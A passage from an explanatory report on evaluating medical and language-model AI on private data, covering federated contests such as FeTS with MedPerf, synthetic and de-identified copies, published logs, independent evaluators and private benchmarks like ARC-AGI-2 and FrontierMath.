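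The organisers divided 9,184 people into training, validation and test sets of about 3,060 each. Teams could download only artificial records with the same layout, which they used to write and debug their code. They uploaded their programs as containers, and the organisers ran these on the real records. For about three months, the organisers published each program's AUROC on the validation set. In the final two weeks, they scored programs on the test set. The best team reached 0.7933 and the second 0.7919. The baseline, a risk score based on genes alone, reached 0.7358.

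The contest kept the records private and gave every team the same test, but it doesn't show which of the two best programs is better. With 983 cases of high cholesterol in the test set, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.009, much larger than the gap of 0.0014 between them. The genetic score used as a baseline was also weak. The winners report that their first model, which used only weight, height, sex and age, scored 0.7356 on the validation set, almost the same as the genetic score's 0.7358. Only about half of the people had the genome data needed to calculate the genetic score, so its result presumably comes from a different group of people than the winning score.

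The submission limits were loose, allowing each team five programs a day for 88 days, or 440 in all. A program can make random guesses by deriving them from each patient's record. If the contest had scored accuracy on a balanced outcome, 440 submissions of random guesses would have reached about 62% on the validation set. In practice nobody came close to the limit, since 90 participants made 345 submissions between them. The final round allowed one submission a day, which is safe only if teams don't see their scores in between.

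A readmission model usually has to learn from the hospital's own patients, so team A would want to train the models inside the hospital as well. The organisers of a contest on predicting COVID-19 diagnoses and hospital stays did this at UW Medicine, a hospital system in Seattle. According to *A Continuously Benchmarked and Crowdsourced Challenge for Rapid Development and Evaluation*, they first tested each container on artificial records in a commercial cloud, where a crash could do no harm. They then trained and scored the working containers on real patient data on a secure server. Team A could invite its five competitors to submit containers in the same way. It would then have much less rebuilding to do, and the developers would choose the settings for their own methods.

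### One test in 32 hospitals

The same approach can work across many hospitals, and the largest example concerns brain tumours. Doctors can use software to mark a tumour on a magnetic resonance (MRI) scan, and a contest called the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge compared 41 such models in 2022. Five were new entries, and the organisers added 36 from a contest the year before. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*. A new model went through these steps:

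1. The team trained its model on 1,251 cases that the organisers had published.
2. It packed the model into a container and uploaded it.
3. The organisers ran the container in an isolated environment, checked its speed and memory use, and converted it to a format that the hospitals' computer departments allowed.
4. Each hospital installed the testing software and ran a reference model, first on toy cases and then on its own scans, to find technical problems.
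5. The hospital ran the submitted models on its patients and returned the results.

The test covered 2,625 patients at 32 institutions on six continents. The main metric was the Dice score, which compares the area P that the model marked with the area T that the experts marked:

Dice = 2 × (overlap of P and T) / (P + T)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and two experts who mark the same tumour typically get about 0.83. The best model's median score was above 0.9 at most hospitals, but it failed badly on some patients. The leading models scored similarly at each hospital, while scores varied much more from one hospital to another. Models from the previous year took the first six places, and the best three new entries came seventh to ninth.

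Most of the cost was people's time. Setting up the software took several weeks because the organisers had to fix problems on computers they couldn't access directly, using emails, video calls and log files. The computing was cheap by comparison. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor, so 2,625 patients would take about 2,260 hours, or roughly $4,500 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier for a fast processor.

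Five institutions could run only some of the models, mostly because older containers didn't work with their graphics processors, and the organisers left four institutions out of the ranking. Mistakes in the labels were harder to spot. After the contest, 16 institutions were able to share scans and labels for 1,201 patients, and an organiser who looked through them found major errors, such as empty masks and duplicate scans, in 125 (10.4%). Leaving these patients out barely changed the results, but nobody could make the same check where the data had to stay inside the hospital.

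Hospitals can do part of this check themselves. Zenk and colleagues sorted the patients by how well a strong model agreed with the expert's label. The 20% of patients with the worst agreement accounted for 54.4% of the major errors, so a hospital could find about half of these errors by reviewing a fifth of its labels.

The labels may also have favoured certain models. At many of the hospitals, older models drew the first version of each outline and experts then corrected it. Where an expert left a doubtful boundary unchanged, a new model that resembled the old ones would score better. The size of this effect is unknown, but any hospital that uses software to speed up labelling takes the same risk.

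The testing software was MedPerf, a free platform that Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) present in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*. They point out that a few scores reveal far less about patients than the weight updates that hospitals exchange when they train a model together. The models can also run without a network connection, so a hospital can see what it is about to send. Early users complained about sparse documentation and error messages that made problems hard to trace.

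The risk moves to the model's owner, who has to give every hospital a copy. A company that sells its model may refuse and offer access over the internet instead. Karargyris and colleagues say that MedPerf can support such models, but then the hospital has to send patient data to the company's servers, or to a cloud service that promises to follow privacy law. The hospital then loses much of the benefit of keeping its data on site.

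### Synthetic and de-identified copies

A synthetic copy is a set of artificial records that a program generates to resemble the real ones. If methods ranked the same way on both, outsiders could compare them on the copy without needing the originals.

The PEGS copy was not suitable for this. The organisers generated each table separately, so an artificial person's questionnaire was unrelated to their genome. In the largest tables they also removed the correlations between columns. The copy was fine for finding bugs, but a model trained on it could learn very little about cholesterol.

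Even a more careful copy can hide the difference between two methods. Suppose patients have two yes-or-no characteristics, each present in half of them and unrelated to the other. Patients with exactly one of the two have a 30% risk of readmission, and all others have a 10% risk. A decision tree can learn this rule and reaches an AUROC of 0.66. A simple points score can't, because neither characteristic alone is related to the risk, so it gets 0.50. If the program that makes the copy preserves how common each characteristic is and how it relates to readmission, but not their combined effect, both methods score 0.50 on the copy.

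Before releasing its copy, a hospital can run ten or so published methods on both the real records and the copy, and publish both sets of scores. If the two rankings agree, outsiders have some reason to trust the copy for comparing similar methods. They have less reason to trust it for a new kind of method, which may depend on a pattern that the program didn't preserve. For example, Wu and colleagues warn that synthetic data often omits rare diseases.

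De-identified copies are safer for ranking methods because they contain real patients' records. The ranking can still change if one method depends on something the hospital removed, such as exact dates or the text of doctors' notes.

### Publishing predictions without the records

Team A could also publish a file with one line for each test patient. Each line would identify the patient by a random number instead of a name, and give each model's prediction and whether the patient was readmitted. Anyone could then compare the models patient by patient or try another metric. The hospital would still have to approve the release, since readmission is medical information, but the file would contain far less than the patients' records.

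Outsiders couldn't use the file to test a new method, because it leaves out the information the method needs. If team A also released its trained weights, outsiders could run its model on their own patients' data. That would show how well the model works elsewhere, but not whether its score in Shanghai was right. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that outsiders who have only the weights can hardly tell what data the model was trained on. Releasing weights can also expose private information, because attackers can sometimes recover training examples from a model.

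Hicsonmez and colleagues want conferences to collect this kind of evidence routinely. They found that the share of papers with public code at five leading conferences fell in 2025, and they doubt that conferences will soon make code compulsory. Their proposal has two levels:

| Level | What authors submit | What reviewers check |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Automatic records of training and testing, including learning curves | Whether the logs agree with the paper |
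| Metrics | The model's outputs and the code that scores them | Whether running the code gives the published numbers |

The conference would publish the reviewers' verdict beside the paper. In a small trial, five experienced reviewers needed about five minutes to check a short scoring script and 45 minutes to an hour for a long one. This check takes much less work than rerunning an experiment and would catch honest mistakes such as a wrongly copied number or a faulty metric.

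Publishing logs would do less to stop dishonest authors, who could forge the outputs. Logs also don't rule out test cases in the training data or a manipulated dataset. Hicsonmez and colleagues concede these points but argue that fraud would at least become harder to commit and to excuse.

Their rules let researchers who test on private data ask for an exemption, though they have to justify it and reviewers may value the experiment less. A full exemption seems unnecessary for most such papers. Hicsonmez and colleagues say that logs rarely raise privacy problems, so team A could submit its logs even if the hospital refused to release the predictions.

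### An outside evaluator

The most thorough solution is for somebody without a stake in the result to run every method. The FeTS organisers did this in the other half of their contest, which compared ways of training one model across many hospitals without pooling their data. Seven teams submitted training methods. The organisers trained a model with each, using the same software, network and one-week limit on simulated time, and scored the models on 570 hidden cases. They also divided the training data among the simulated hospitals in a way the teams hadn't seen, so no team could gain by tuning its method to a particular division.

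This setup removes the usual reason to suspect that authors tuned their own method more than the others, but only for choices the evaluator controls. The teams chose their other settings themselves beforehand, and some had probably tried more settings than others.

Hicsonmez and colleagues discuss a permanent version, in which authors would upload their code, model and data to a secure server. The server would rerun the experiment, and a language model would check the code for cheating, such as stored answers. They think it would be too expensive and complicated to run in the near future. The hospital would also have to send its records to the server, which many hospitals couldn't do. Team A could more easily invite one independent statistician to work inside the hospital, run the competitors' code and publish the result whatever it is.

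### Private tests for language models

Developers of language-model benchmarks mostly hide their questions for a different reason, to keep them out of training data. Vintar and colleagues sort benchmarks by how much outsiders can see. Some are fully public. Others have public questions but hidden answers, are shared only with researchers, or stay entirely inside one company. Each added restriction makes contamination less likely but leaves fewer people able to check the questions.

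Testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending the developer the questions. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from 2025, therefore has separate test sets. One is public. The testers use a "semi-private" set for commercial models, accepting that the developers' servers will receive the puzzles. They reserve a fully private set for contest entries that run without an internet connection. Scores from different sets aren't strictly comparable, because the puzzles differ.

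It also matters who paid for the questions. In January 2025 it became widely known that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and could see most of the problems and solutions. A month earlier, the company had announced a record score on it. Epoch AI, the research group that made the test, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that Epoch was holding some back to check the scores. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on them. But its rivals had no such access, and a developer can benefit from seeing a test even without training on it, for example by learning which kinds of problem to prepare its model for.

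Makers of private tests can reduce such doubts with almost no effort by publishing a list of everyone who has seen the questions or answers, with the dates. They can also report each model's score separately on the questions its developer has never received.
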